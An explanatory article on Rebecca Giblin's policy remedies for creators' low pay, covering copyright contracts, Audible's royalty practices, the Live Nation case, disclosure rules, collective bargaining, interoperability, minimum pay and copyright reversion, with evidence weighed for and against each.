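# Rebecca Giblin's policy remedies for creators' bargaining power

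## Why does Giblin not rely on stronger copyright or antitrust alone?

Rebecca Giblin is a copyright scholar at Melbourne Law School who studies why creators, such as authors, musicians and screenwriters, earn so little from their copyrights. She directs the Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia and leads the Author's Interest Project, according to ProMarket. Her policy proposals appear mainly in two co-written books. *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), with the writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow, is about the companies that stand between creators and their audiences. *Copyright Reversion* (2025), with Joshua Yuvaraj of the University of Auckland, is about returning copyright to creators after they have transferred it.

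Lawmakers have usually tried to help creators by making copyright longer or broader. Yuvaraj and Giblin observe that as copyright has expanded greatly over recent decades, the big firms exploiting it have become more valuable, while creators' wages have stagnated or fallen. This is only a correlation, so the argument that stronger copyright mostly enriches those firms rests on how creators' contracts work.

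### From contract to chokepoint

A novelist or songwriter usually starts out owning the copyright in a new work. To reach an audience, most need a publisher, label or studio, which asks for rights in return. The contract may be an assignment, which transfers the copyright, or a licence, which only permits use of the work. Whoever controls the copyright afterwards is the rightsholder. In an earlier summary of the evidence, Yuvaraj and Giblin noted that creators often have to grant all rights, worldwide, for the full copyright term. In many countries, that term is the creator's lifetime plus 70 years.

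Creators and publishers sign contracts before anyone knows what the work is worth. A publisher pays for many projects, expects most to lose money, and takes every right it can get to each one in case it becomes a hit. Yuvaraj and Giblin accept that this is rational, but they use Superman to show where it can lead. His creators, Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, assigned all rights in the 1930s for $130, and the character went on to earn billions for other people. Almost 40 years later, after bad publicity, Warner Brothers agreed to give the two men health insurance, a modest annuity and credit for their creation. Superman is an extreme case, but ordinary publishing and recording contracts have the same structure.

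Whether creators can hold out for better terms depends on how many other buyers there are. A market with one dominant buyer, or so few that they can push down what sellers are paid, is called a monopsony, the buyer-side equivalent of a monopoly. Giblin and Doctorow picture an hourglass, with audiences at one end, masses of creators at the other, and a company in the narrow middle. They call the middle a chokepoint because the company there can take an outsized share of the money. They don't object to middlemen as such, and they consider bookshops, agents, publishers and labels useful.

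Audible, Amazon's audiobook business, shows how a company gains power over its suppliers. Audible sells subscriptions and encrypts its audiobooks so that only approved software can play them. A listener who moves to a competitor has to abandon a library or maintain two. Authors and publishers then have to sell through Audible, because that is where the listeners are. Even competitors that would pay authors fairly struggle to get started, since they must first persuade listeners to switch despite the inconvenience. The company can then cut what its suppliers receive. Audible did so through a perk that kept subscribers loyal. They could return audiobooks months later, even after finishing them, and Audible took the royalty back from the author each time.

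Recorded music is similarly concentrated. Three companies control almost 70% of the world market for recordings, and they own the three music publishers that control almost 60% of song rights. The labels themselves complain about bargaining power when they are the weaker party. For years they asked lawmakers for help because YouTube, which dominates video streaming, paid them less than Spotify and Apple did.

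Giblin and Doctorow trace chokepoints to oligarchy, the concentration of wealth in a few hands. An economics blogger's *Book review* (2023) argues that chokepoints also create oligarchy, since Google and Facebook did not need one to get started. That seems right, and it slightly strengthens the case for tackling lock-in directly.

### What happens to an added right

If a legislature gives creators a new right, or twenty more years of an old one, the next standard contract will list it among the rights the creator hands over. The creator has no more buyers to choose from than before, so buyers have little reason to pay more.

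The 1998 extension of the US copyright term is close to a test of whether stronger copyright helps creators. In almost every case, the extra years went to whoever already held the rights, although supporters had talked about authors providing for their children and grandchildren. Yuvaraj and Giblin report that since at least 1919, standard contracts between US songwriters and music publishers have given the publisher the benefit of any future term extension. Giblin's *A New Copyright Bargain?* (2018) had already listed "copyright will get authors paid" among the failed assumptions behind current law.

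Doctorow, writing alone, illustrates the point with sampling, the reuse of pieces of old recordings in new ones. Musicians gained a right to charge for samples. According to Doctorow's *A Lever Without a Fulcrum Is Just a Stick* (2020), labels increasingly required new artists to sign away their future sampling income, then charged those same artists for the samples they used. Pluralistic's *What is Chokepoint Capitalism?* (2022), also by Doctorow alone, repeats an estimate that the Beastie Boys would have lost $19.8 million on 2.5 million sales of *Paul's Boutique* if they had cleared every sample. Doctorow adds that another hundred years of copyright would give today's hip-hop artists no more bargaining power against three labels.

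All of this applies only to rights that a creator can sign away, so it does not apply to the reversion rights Giblin favours, which no contract can remove.

### Incentives and rewards

Giblin responds to the claim that "creators deserve more copyright" by asking which part of copyright is meant. She distinguishes incentives, which are whatever it takes to get works made and then kept available, from rewards, which creators deserve beyond that because they have given the public something of value. Political debate tends to blur the two, combining what investors need with what creators deserve into a single argument for longer copyright terms.

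One can estimate the incentive part. A dollar due in *t* years, at an interest rate *r*, is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. Giblin takes her figures from a brief that a group of economists submitted to the US Supreme Court. At 7% interest after inflation, a dollar is worth 93 cents today if it arrives in a year, less than half a cent if it arrives in 80 years, and about a tenth of a cent if it arrives in a century. That assumes the work keeps selling steadily, and most works don't. Sales of a typical novel become negligible within a year. Given discounting and falling sales, Yuvaraj and Giblin report a consensus that about 25 years of exclusivity, or less, is enough incentive to produce even the most expensive works.

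Actual copyright terms last far longer than the incentive requires, so the extra years need another justification. On Giblin's account, the public has no reason to care who receives the incentive part, provided the works appear and stay available. It should care a great deal who receives the rewards part, because that part is granted on the basis of the creator's moral claim. If a label captures that money, the public is paying for extra years of copyright that are no longer justified.

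The two are much easier to tell apart in year 80 than in year three. A hit's early profits also cover the losses on flops, and labels defend their share by citing the cost of finding and marketing artists and the risk of signing new ones. The distinction is therefore more useful for arguing about old works that still earn money than for deciding how a publisher and an author should divide the first year's sales.

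### Recoupment and streaming pay

Even a creator with a royalty clause may wait a long time for money. Record labels commonly practise recoupment, which means they treat most of the cost of producing and distributing a recording as a debt and collect it from the artist's royalties alone.

Yuvaraj and Giblin give the example of a 1970s band that owes its label $150,000 and earns a 5% royalty. Only the royalty counts against the debt, so the label keeps everything until the music has brought in $3 million. By the time revenue reaches $150,000, the label has taken in as much as the band owes, though the label has other costs to meet. At a 25% royalty, closer to what new acts now get, the band would clear the same debt at $600,000. Labels don't publish how many acts recoup, but Richard Burgess, a music industry expert whom Yuvaraj and Giblin cite, estimates that fewer than 5% of acts signed to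 the majors do.

Artists in the 1970s often signed for royalties of as little as 4%, when pressing and shipping records was expensive. Digital distribution has removed much of that cost, but the contracts last for the whole copyright term, so the label can keep paying the same 4%.

The book reports that in 2019 streaming brought in two thirds of UK recorded-music revenue, while streaming royalties made up 6% of artists' music-related income. These percentages measure different things, because artists' music income also includes concerts and teaching. Research commissioned by the Intellectual Property Office (2021), the UK agency responsible for copyright policy, found that concerts and teaching are the main ways music creators earn a living, so streaming could be a small part of their music income even under generous contracts. The same research puts streaming at 58% of recording rightsholders'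 revenue in 2020, compared with the book's two thirds for 2019. A broader definition of revenue probably explains the gap.

The choice of years matters even more. Yuvaraj and Giblin point out that the recorded-music business more than doubled its revenue between 2015 and 2023, but 2015 was near the bottom of a long slump. The Intellectual Property Office study, which starts earlier, found that UK income from physical sales, downloads and streaming fell in real terms between 2000 and 2019, by 41% for featured artists and studio producers and by 51% for record companies. From 2008 to 2019, performers' and producers' income from recording rights stayed roughly level, at about £300 million in 2019 prices, while what was left for the labels fell from about £950 million to £765 million. These estimates rest on average royalty rates and count revenue, not profit, and the researchers found evidence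 that labels' manufacturing and distribution costs had fallen. Still, the figures don't fit a simple story in which streaming moved money from artists to labels.

### Antitrust and the Live Nation case

Antitrust law lets governments limit the power of concentrated buyers by blocking mergers, prohibiting exclusionary conduct and breaking companies up. Giblin and Doctorow want more of it. But Justin O'Connor reports in a review for The Conversation that they also regard it as very difficult and incomplete, because it often misses other forms of lock-in and companies with billions to spend can find ways around it.

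Legal doctrine is part of the difficulty with relying on antitrust. O'Connor's review recounts how the Chicago School of economics, especially the jurist Robert Bork, persuaded US policymakers that a monopoly is acceptable if it is efficient and gives consumers low prices. On that test, a company that forces down what it pays suppliers, in this case creators, and passes some of the savings on to customers looks harmless. So Giblin and Doctorow propose other tools alongside antitrust: disclosure of how much works earn, time limits on copyright contracts, interoperability between platforms, collective action and minimum pay.

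The case against Live Nation, one of the book's examples, illustrates what antitrust can do and how long it takes. The company promotes concerts, controls venues and sells tickets through Ticketmaster. The US Justice Department and a large group of states sued it in May 2024. The department settled a week into the trial, in March 2026, but 33 states and Washington, D.C. carried on and won a jury verdict on 15 April. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti and Coalition of States Win Trial Against Live Nation* (2026), the jury found that Ticketmaster unlawfully maintains a monopoly over ticketing at major venues. It also found that Live Nation makes artists who play its large amphitheatres use its promotion services. This second practice is very nearly a chokepoint in Giblin and Doctorow's sense, because artists who need the venue have to accept its promoter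 too.

None of this has changed the company's structure yet. Under the federal settlement, Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, sell 13 venues and limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years. As of 24 November 2026, the judge had yet to decide whether that settlement serves the public interest or rule on the company's attempts to undo the verdict, according to Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026). Live Nation argues that the states never proved economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury, as Houghton reported in *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict* (2026). If the verdict stands, a separate trial on remedies could begin in February 2027. The states will ask the judge there to split off Ticketmaster, and appeals would probably run into 2028. Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports that the Justice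 Department cited the delay in defending its settlement, telling the court that the deal frees artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win.

Any breakup would therefore come about four years after the complaint, even though the states have so far won the case. The jury's overcharge figure, $1.72 a ticket before the law triples it, measures what fans lost, not what artists lost. A breakup might well get artists better terms on future tours, but it wouldn't help a songwriter who assigned a copyright in 1975.

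### Are there simply too many creators?

A rival to the chokepoint explanation of low pay is that many people want to do creative work and will do it for very little, which lowers the price of that work. The price might fall just as far with thirty labels as with three.

Music provides good evidence for this. The Intellectual Property Office study calls the labour market "over-supplied", and 47% of the musicians it surveyed earned less than £10,000 from music in 2019. Musicians signed to major labels reported the highest median income, £51,816, compared with £12,944 for those who release their own recordings. Labels presumably pick artists who are already doing well, so the gap doesn't show that signing raises pay. But it is some evidence against the view that the major labels are the main reason musicians are poor.

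The final study of music streaming by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that neither record labels nor streaming services were likely to be making significant excess profits that they could share with creators. *Music streaming report published*, the CMA's November 2022 announcement of its conclusions, says that the number of artists releasing music doubled from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020. An artist could expect to earn around £12,000 from 12 million UK streams in 2021, but fewer than 1% of artists got that many. Average royalty rates in major-label deals rose from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021. An interim summary by the CMA accepted that the recording market was highly concentrated, but attributed artists' outcomes to largely unrelated factors, such as the sharp rise in the number of artists and the large back catalogue now available to stream.

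This is a serious problem for the monopsony diagnosis, at least in recorded music. If labels or streaming services were holding down artists' pay, the money should show up in their profits. Yuvaraj and Giblin cite a parliamentary inquiry that found historic levels of profitability at the major labels, but record profits can still be no higher than investors would demand for the risk. Some of the money may have gone to listeners, since the CMA found that consumer prices fell by more than 20% in real terms between 2009 and 2021. The CMA study covers only UK music streaming and has no bearing on Audible's returns policy or Live Nation's amphitheatres.

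The regulator was closer to Giblin on remedies, though. It concluded that measures to improve competition would not address creators' concerns, that other kinds of policy would be needed, and that policymakers should judge whether the existing split of revenue is fair. Someone could reject much of the monopsony argument about music and still agree that antitrust alone won't raise musicians' pay.

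Yuvaraj and Giblin concede much of the oversupply argument. They say that creative labour markets have too many workers and that many creators accept less than they would for duller jobs. They cite the US screen actors' union, which forbids its members to work below the union minimum because the temptation to do so is so strong. In their account, oversupply and concentration together weaken creators' bargaining position. A creator who asks for better terms fears losing the deal to someone else, and may not get another offer because there are few buyers left.

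An oversupply of creators explains a poor opening offer quite well, but it is much worse at explaining why a singer still gets 4% from a recording that has sold for fifty years, because by then no newcomer can replace that recording. The long contract explains this better. Oversupply also doesn't settle the rewards argument, which concerns who should receive the money a work earns beyond what was needed to get it made.

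The concession does mean that better contracts would not give most creators a living. The Intellectual Property Office researchers found no evidence that recordings had ever provided substantial income for large numbers of musicians, even in the 1990s, when total revenues were higher. Returning rights or improving royalties can help creators whose work has found an audience, but can't do much for the far larger number whose work hasn't.

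## How would disclosure, collective bargaining, interoperability and minimum pay work?

The first and most modest remedy that Giblin and Doctorow propose in the second half of *Chokepoint Capitalism* is a transparency right, a legal right for creators to see how their work is used and what it earns. Their main example is the dispute over Audible's returns.

### What Audible's authors could not see

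Independent authors and small publishers sell audiobooks on Audible through its self-service platform, ACX. In 2020 some of them saw sales of well-reviewed books collapse, and a few royalty statements showed negative sales. Audible reported only net sales, which are sales minus returns. A statement showing 20 sales could mean 20 sold and none returned, or 220 sold and 200 returned. Giblin and Doctorow recount that the Perth writer Susan May asked Audible how many of her sales had been returned, and the company wouldn't tell her. In October 2020, a glitch put three weeks of returns into one day's figures, and authors discovered that returns had cancelled hundreds or even thousands of their sales.

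An author who can't see gross sales can't tell whether low royalties come from weak sales or from deductions, and so doesn't know there is anything to dispute. How much the authors lost is still unclear, and both estimates here come from their side. They claimed to have lost 15% to 50% of their royalties, according to RAIN News' *Audible makes changes to its maligned audiobook royalty rules*. Colleen Cross, a novelist and former forensic accountant, estimated "hundreds of millions of dollars" over a couple of years, a figure Doctorow repeats in Publishers Weekly's *We Wrote a Book About Why Audible Won't Sell Our Book*.

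Two authors' companies sued Audible and lost. In *Golden Unicorn Enters., Inc. v. Audible, Inc* (2024), the Second Circuit held that the contract let Audible deduct every return and report only net sales. The contract did not require Audible to disclose the number of returns. The plaintiffs also argued that Audible had wrongly encouraged returns, but they couldn't separate the returns it encouraged from those that would have happened anyway.

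A statutory transparency right would have changed the outcome on disclosure, because it would apply whatever the contract said. It might not have helped with the other claim, since even complete sales records don't show why a listener returned a book. In *How Audible steals from creators*, Doctorow (2022) says the book's chapter explains how disclosure laws in just three states, New York, California and Washington, could shift millions of dollars to creators worldwide. Many of the companies that pay creators are based in those states.

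An obvious objection to disclosure is that seeing the accounts doesn't improve the deal. In a second case against Audible, a publisher complained that subscription streaming paid far less than it had expected. Authors Alliance's *Independent Publisher's Lawsuit Against Audible Fails* (2025) reports that the publisher lost in February 2025 because its licence covered future formats and promised a percentage of net receipts, with no fixed payment per copy. Better statements would have documented the low pay but not changed those terms.

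Audible's new royalty system has the same limitation. In *Audible's new royalty model brings more ways to earn* (2026), ACX promises more detailed earnings statements. Each month Audible takes a member's subscription fee, minus taxes and other fees, and divides it among the titles the member used, in proportion to their prices. If $12 is left for a $20 audiobook and a $10 one, the $20 audiobook is allotted $8, and an author on the 50% royalty rate receives $4. Authors will be able to check this calculation, but Audible sets the prices that determine each title's share. Anyone who doesn't accept the new system by the end of 2026 has to stop selling through ACX.

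### Europe's duty to report

Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) already requires member states to ensure that authors and performers receive comprehensive information about the use of their work at least once a year, including the types of use and all the revenue generated. Whoever took the licence or assignment must provide this information, as must their successors. The requirement has applied to creators' contracts since 7 June 2022. A statement showing only net sales would probably not satisfy the requirement.

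The effects so far look small. Källén (2026), in *Effekterna av EU:s upphovsrättsdirektiv för yrkesverksamma kulturskapare i Sverige*, surveyed 15 Swedish creators' organisations about the EU copyright directive's rules on fair pay, information and cancelling contracts. Nine said the rules had strengthened their members' position only to a very limited extent, and five said they hadn't strengthened it. Some creators now get more information. Publishers have to report to literary translators, which they didn't do before, and some authors can follow their sales in real time.

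Reporting elsewhere is patchy. The European Writers' Council's *EWC Position Paper on the 5th Anniversary of the entry into force* (2026) says up to 80–85% of authors get no figures on library and commercial e-lending. For music, Pivot Law's *Five Years After DSM Directive* summarises a 2024 survey of nearly 10,000 artists. It says about 77% of artists signed to labels don't receive the information the law entitles them to, but also that 35.3% have received it. These figures are inconsistent, but either would mean that most signed artists don't get the information.

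Most of this evidence comes from organisations that campaign for creators and want stronger rules. Still, the Swedish organisations give specific reasons for the weak results. Creators there can mostly use the rules only against the first company that acquires their rights, such as a publisher, and not against a streaming service later in the chain. There are no sanctions. The government also chose not to set up a cheap way to resolve disputes, so a creator has to go to court against a company that may be a source of future work. Ten of the 15 organisations told Källén that fear of losing work greatly influences the number of lawsuits. None knew of a court ruling on these rules.

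In May 2026, the European Commission began gathering evidence on how the directive has worked, Mann (2026) reported in *EC consults on copyright update*. Its more detailed consultation in September asked about AI, piracy of live events, a payment right for music performers and producers, and scientific research. Reporting to creators was not among the four topics listed in The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

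### Bargaining together

Audible's authors achieved more by campaigning together than by suing. Three writers' organisations sent the company a public letter signed by 13,000 authors. Audible had been deducting royalties when listeners returned books up to 365 days after purchase. From January 2021 it cut that period to seven days, and from March it showed authors the returns it was still deducting. It also agreed to let authors withdraw a book after 90 days on sale, although those sharing royalties with a producer needed the producer's consent. The Authors Guild's *Statement on Audible and ACX Updated Terms* lists what the company had not conceded: a full account of past returns, repayment of the royalties it had taken back, and an end to deductions when someone had listened to more than a quarter of a book.

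The campaign depended on an accidental disclosure. Before the glitch, each author had a puzzling royalty statement, and nobody could show that they all had the same problem. Confidential contracts make it just as hard to compare pay. Nunu, Mosoreanu and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in the creative industries for the European Commission's *Study on contractual practices affecting the transfer of copyright and related rights*, and some were reluctant to discuss contract clauses because they had signed non-disclosure agreements.

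Competition law makes it risky to go further and bargain over rates. Freelance authors are legally small businesses, so if a hundred of them agree not to accept less than a certain royalty, a regulator can treat them as competitors fixing a price. In *Antitrust Interoperability Remedies*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp explains that US law restricts what a company does on its own only if it is dominant, but is much stricter about agreements between separate businesses. Audible can therefore offer thousands of authors the same royalty, while the authors could face a price-fixing claim for jointly refusing it. Employees can usually bargain through a union because labour law protects them, but many creators aren't employees.

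*Book review* quotes Giblin and Doctorow's view that individual solutions can't win workers a fair deal, just as recycling can't fix climate change. They want the law to make collective action easier. One example they give is the seven thousand Hollywood writers who fired their agents, which few of them could have risked alone. In June 2026, the European Writers' Council was still asking for a right of collective action and for competition law to let authors' associations publish advice on fees.

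There is some evidence that collective agreements help. In the study by Nunu and colleagues, film and television performers reported more bargaining power and attributed it to agreements their unions had negotiated. Authors in the same industry still had little bargaining power and often sold all their rights for a single payment. Among literary authors, 78% said they didn't benefit from any collective agreement. In music, where 83% of creators deal directly with labels, publishers and other buyers, 38% said their bargaining power had fallen over five years. The study relied on interviews and 747 survey responses, and these professions differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

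Collective bargaining also has drawbacks. A minimum royalty would apply to small publishers as well as Amazon, could raise prices for readers, and might shut out beginners who would accept less to get started. Giblin and Doctorow see collective action as a way to counter powerful buyers, an argument that is much stronger for authors dealing with Audible than for those dealing with a small press that competes with dozens of others. An exemption from competition law could therefore cover only small sellers who negotiate with large buyers.

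### Opening digital locks

Interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's, would address the lock-in that Audible's encryption creates. Audible doesn't let independent authors or even Penguin Random House choose whether their audiobooks are encrypted. Doctorow explains that a 1998 US copyright law makes it a crime to sell a tool that removes such encryption, even if the customer paid for the book and only wants to play it in another app. The crime is punishable by five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. A rival shop therefore can't offer new customers an easy way to bring their old audiobooks.

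Giblin and Doctorow want interoperability rights that would prevent this kind of lock-in. For audiobooks, these rights would let a competitor supply a converter without Audible's permission. Authors would benefit indirectly, and only if listeners switched, rival shops grew, and those shops offered better royalties to attract books.

Amazon says the locks protect creators from piracy. Giblin and Doctorow reply that tools for removing them are freely available online, and that people who won't pay can easily find illegal copies. This is a strong argument about determined pirates but a weaker one about ordinary customers, some of whom might start sharing files if every competing app came with a legal converter. Copying a book for a friend could remain illegal, but it would be easier.

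The book makes a similar argument about Apple, which controls what people can install on an iPhone. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple over that control. Apple says its customers prefer a closed system. Giblin and Doctorow compare this to East German officials' claim that the Berlin Wall was there to keep outsiders out, and suggest that Apple "just let Epic install a gate and see if anyone goes through". That would fairly test what customers want, but it wouldn't settle what Epic should pay for access to a system that Apple built.

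Hovenkamp thinks courts and legislatures can usefully require dominant companies to make their products interoperable, which is often less disruptive than breaking them up. He gives the example of AT&T, which refused to connect a competitor's long-distance service to its telephone network. An appeals court agreed that this was anticompetitive, and AT&T's monopoly was important to its decision. Hovenkamp objects to imposing the same duty on companies that aren't dominant. He argues that a proposed US law, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would do this, creating enforcement costs and letting competitors free-ride on other companies' investments without making markets more competitive.

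Audible probably passes Hovenkamp's test, if Doctorow is right that its market share exceeds 90% in many genres. Legalising converters is also milder than most of what Hovenkamp discusses, because Audible wouldn't have to build anything or share live data with a competitor. But Audible could keep changing its encryption to break the converters, and stopping that would take the kind of supervision that worries Hovenkamp.

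Subscriptions may make converters less useful. Audible now has an all-you-can-listen catalogue, and someone who listens that way has no purchased library to move. That listener can already leave more easily, so a rival would have to compete mainly on catalogue and price.

### A floor under pay

An hourly minimum wage wouldn't suit a novelist, who may spend years on a book before anyone agrees to buy it. According to O'Connor's review for The Conversation, Giblin and Doctorow are less interested in hourly rates than in rules to secure proper payment from licences, resales and streaming. The companies that use the work would pay first, though they might pass some of the cost on to audiences.

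European law already has a loose version of minimum pay. Article 18 of the 2019 directive entitles creators to "appropriate and proportionate" pay, without naming a figure. The organisations Källén surveyed said that royalties in new recording contracts had risen slightly, and that a framework agreement in film and television now includes a limited extra payment for hits. But ten of the 15 said that buyouts, in which a creator sells all rights outright, were as common as before. Publishers and producers defend low fees by saying that their own revenue is falling, a claim that creators can't easily challenge without seeing the accounts.

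Some of the Swedish organisations want a right to payment that creators can't sign away, such as one for musicians whose recordings are streamed. Buyers demand every new right in their next standard contract, but creators would be unable to give this one up. It wouldn't guarantee much money, though, because someone would still have to set the rate and collect the payments.

Whether a minimum rate would leave some creators without deals depends on how much power buyers have. Suppose a publisher can sign nine authors for $1,000 each but would have to offer $1,100 to get a tenth, and must pay everyone the same. The tenth author costs it $2,000: $1,100 for that author plus an extra $100 for each of the other nine. If the tenth book is worth $1,500 to the publisher, it stops at nine. A legal minimum of $1,100 would raise both pay and the number of books, because the publisher would have to pay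 the first nine that much anyway, and signing the tenth would add only $1,100 to its costs.

A minimum works only if the publisher was holding pay down to begin with and the minimum isn't too high. At $1,600, the publisher would turn down the tenth book and any other worth less than that. If publishers already compete hard for authors, even a small increase could mean fewer contracts. The British regulator found that record labels were unlikely to be making significant excess profits, which suggests that this risk is real in music. A minimum rate there could help the musicians who keep their deals at the expense of those who lose them.

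### Public jobs and shared ownership

In the book's final chapter, Giblin and Doctorow link calls for a job guarantee to the New Deal programmes that employed American artists in the 1930s. Under the guarantee, as O'Connor describes it, everyone who needed a job, artist or not, could get socially useful work at a decent wage. Taxpayers would presumably pay for it, as they did in the 1930s. The guarantee would also help people bargain, because a writer who could get a decent job could refuse a bad contract. O'Connor's review presents the guarantee as an alternative to a universal basic income, which it calls expensive and somewhat individualised.

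Unlike better contracts, a job guarantee could support creators whose work hasn't found a paying audience. But someone would have to decide which art counts as socially useful, and secure creative jobs might attract still more people to an overcrowded field. *Book review*, by an economics blogger, expresses doubts about job guarantees for cultural workers and about whether cooperatives can grow large enough to matter.

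The book's proposal for collective ownership includes cooperatives, in which creators and audiences would run platforms themselves. A cooperative audiobook shop would face the same locked-in listeners as any other newcomer, so it would benefit from legal converters. It would also need authors who were free to sell through it. Under Audible's new terms, authors get a 50% royalty rate if they sell only through Audible, Amazon and Apple Books, and 30% if they sell elsewhere too, so adding the cooperative would cut an exclusive author's rate by two fifths. Berg (2025) reported in *Audible Can't Close Book On Audiobook Monopoly Suit* that a federal judge allowed a romance novelist's lawsuit over Audible's exclusivity agreements to go ahead in June 2025.

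## When should creators get their rights back?

Reversion, the return of copyright to the creator after a transfer, is the remedy Giblin has researched most. It comes in two forms. Under a time limit, rights return after a fixed number of years, however well the rightsholder has looked after the work. Under a use-it-or-lose-it right, they return only if the rightsholder isn't exploiting them.

Time limits suit works that keep earning. Yuvaraj and Giblin (2025), in *Best-Practice Principles for Copyright Reversion Mechanisms*, consider what 10- or 20-year limits would have done for artists who signed for 4% royalties in the 1970s. Those artists could have renegotiated to around 12% in the 1990s and at least 25% today. They might never have had to leave their labels, because by then everyone knew what the recordings were worth and a competitor could have bid for them. To help those artists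 now, a new law would have to cut existing contracts short, because a 20-year limit on new contracts alone would have no effect for 20 years.

Use-it-or-lose-it rights are for neglected works. Madeleine St John's novel *The Women in Black* went out of print soon after its publication in 1993. Another publisher reissued it in 2012 and sold more than 100,000 copies. Most neglected books would earn far less, but digital publishing, and now AI translation and narration, let a reissue pay for itself on fewer sales. Authors can often reclaim out-of-print books under their contracts, and the UK's Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society found that 63% of those who did so then earned more money.

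### How long does an investor need?

At 7% interest, a dollar due in 80 years is worth less than half a cent today, but one due in 25 years is worth about 18 cents, or 48 cents at 3% interest. If a work earned the same amount every year for 80 years, the first 25 years would supply about 82% of its present value at 7%, and a publisher that stood to lose the rest would presumably offer less.

The case for a 25-year limit therefore depends heavily on sales falling with age. If income drops by 10% a year, the first 25 years supply almost 99% of its present value at 7% interest, and about 97% at 3%. Income often falls faster than that. A 2013 study from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis found that most songs lose 65% of their value in a year and make almost all their money in the first five years. At that rate, Yuvaraj and Giblin's estimate of 25 years looks generous for most songs.

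Contracts between publishers also provide evidence of how long publishers need to hold rights. A German publisher that buys translation rights to a novel has nearly all the original publisher's costs, plus the translator's fee. The economist Paul Crosby and colleagues analysed over 9,000 international licensing deals and found that five years was the most common term for translation rights, at 42.5% of deals, and that 62% lasted seven years or less. This is good evidence that publishers will invest without owning rights for a century, but weaker evidence about first publication, because the German publisher can see how the book sold in its original market before bidding.

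Hits are a harder case, because they pay for the flops and lose value more slowly than the average work. Streaming may also be lengthening music's commercial life, but there isn't yet enough data to say by how much. The head of HarperCollins has described the publisher's growing income from older books as "almost like an annuity". Yuvaraj and Giblin take this as a sign that publishers now earn more from old books than their investment justifies. But it could also mean that publishers have started to count on that income when deciding what to buy.

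US rightsholders raised the investment objection in the 1960s, when the Copyright Office proposed that rights return automatically after 25 years. In *US Termination Rights*, Yuvaraj and Giblin (2025) recount that book publishers called the idea "devastating" and the music industry predicted its "death knell". Irwin Karp, who represented authors, replied that publishers already lost their rights if an author died before the 28th year of copyright, and that nobody had shown any harm from this. Congress still settled on 35 years.

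### What happened when authors reclaimed books

Australia and the UK have no general reversion right in their statutes, so authors there depend on their contracts. Yuvaraj and Giblin examined 145 Australian publishing contracts from the archive of the Australian Society of Authors, in a study they described as exploratory. They found serious deficiencies, including ambiguous terms that left authors unsure of their rights. As in music publishing, some contracts gave the publisher any future extension of copyright. An authors' society may hold a disproportionate number of bad contracts, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problems that occur than of their frequency.

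Giblin then led Untapped, a project to bring lost Australian books back. A preliminary survey had found that 16% of novels that had won the Miles Franklin, Australia's most prestigious literary prize, were unavailable to Australians in any form. Library experts from around the country chose culturally important books that were out of print. The team helped authors and heirs reclaim the rights, and republished 161 titles as ebooks in December 2021. In the first year, readers bought 5,923 copies and libraries made almost 16,000 loans. The team also sold print rights, which put 148 titles back on physical shelves and earned authors an advance of almost $500 per title.

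That works out at about 37 sales and 100 loans per title. It was reasonable for the original publishers to ignore these books, since the same number of good new ones would have earned them more. The result still supports a use-it-or-lose-it right, because a book can earn too little to interest its publisher and still be worth reissuing for its author and readers.

Untapped can't show what would happen if every neglected book became available again. Experts picked the titles for their importance, library partners helped with the project, and a research team did work that authors would normally have to do or pay for. An ordinary out-of-print novel would probably do worse. The project also had no comparison group of similar books that stayed out of print.

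Another study by Giblin's team compared library ebooks across countries, using books by significant authors who died between 1962 and 1967. Their work was out of copyright in Canada and New Zealand but still protected in Australia. Commercial publishers invested in digitising the books at substantially higher rates where copyright had expired, so holding exclusive rights didn't guarantee that anyone would use them. After reversion, unlike after expiry, a new publisher still has to find the author and agree a price.

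### Four working models

No contract can remove the US termination right, but a creator must usually wait 35 years and then act within a five-year window, with between two and ten years' notice. University of Idaho Library's *Reversion of Rights* gives the example of a work published in 1978, for which the window ran from 2013 to 2018 and the last date for notice was in 2016. Anyone who missed that date lost the right. The comics artist Dan DeCarlo, who created Sabrina the Teenage Witch, lost in court because he counted 35 years from publication instead of from his contracts.

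Musicians face a further obstacle because the right doesn't cover works made for hire, which US law treats as the employer's, and labels routinely describe recordings that way in their contracts. In 1999 a congressional staffer, at the request of the labels' trade association, quietly added sound recordings to the legal definition. Musicians got the change reversed after almost a year of campaigning. Labels still argue that recordings are works made for hire, and they have usually settled with artists who challenge this, so no higher court has clearly ruled on the question.

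To see who uses termination, Yuvaraj, Giblin and colleagues collected all the notices in the Copyright Office's online catalogue from 1977 to 2020. According to Yuvaraj and Giblin, the number of works covered by notices under the 35-year rule was at most 1.6% of the number registered in the corresponding years, 1978 to 1985. Only 840 of the works covered were literary, and 305 of those were by Francine Pascal, who wrote *Sweet Valley High*. Stephen King and Nora Roberts were also among the heaviest users. Yuvaraj and Giblin infer that 35 years is too long for anyone but the most successful creators.

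The low figure is hard to interpret. When Mark Twain lobbied Congress in 1906, he said that only one book in 1,000 outlived the 42-year copyright term of the time. If that is still roughly true, 1.6% may represent a large share of the works worth reclaiming. A notice also doesn't prove that the creator got the rights back. The catalogue contains errors and doesn't record cases in which a publisher offered better terms to avoid a notice, for which the researchers found only anecdotal evidence.

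France has a use-it-or-lose-it right for books that can be updated as the industry changes. An author can end the contract if the publisher fails to exploit the book permanently and continuously, in print or digital form. A collective agreement between authors and publishers, which the government made binding in 2014, sets out what publishers must do. For example, a printed book must be listed as available in a major trade database, and an ebook must be offered in at least one non-proprietary format. An author can reclaim neglected digital rights even if the printed book is selling well. The two sides must consider revisions to the agreement every five years, and any changes also apply to existing contracts.

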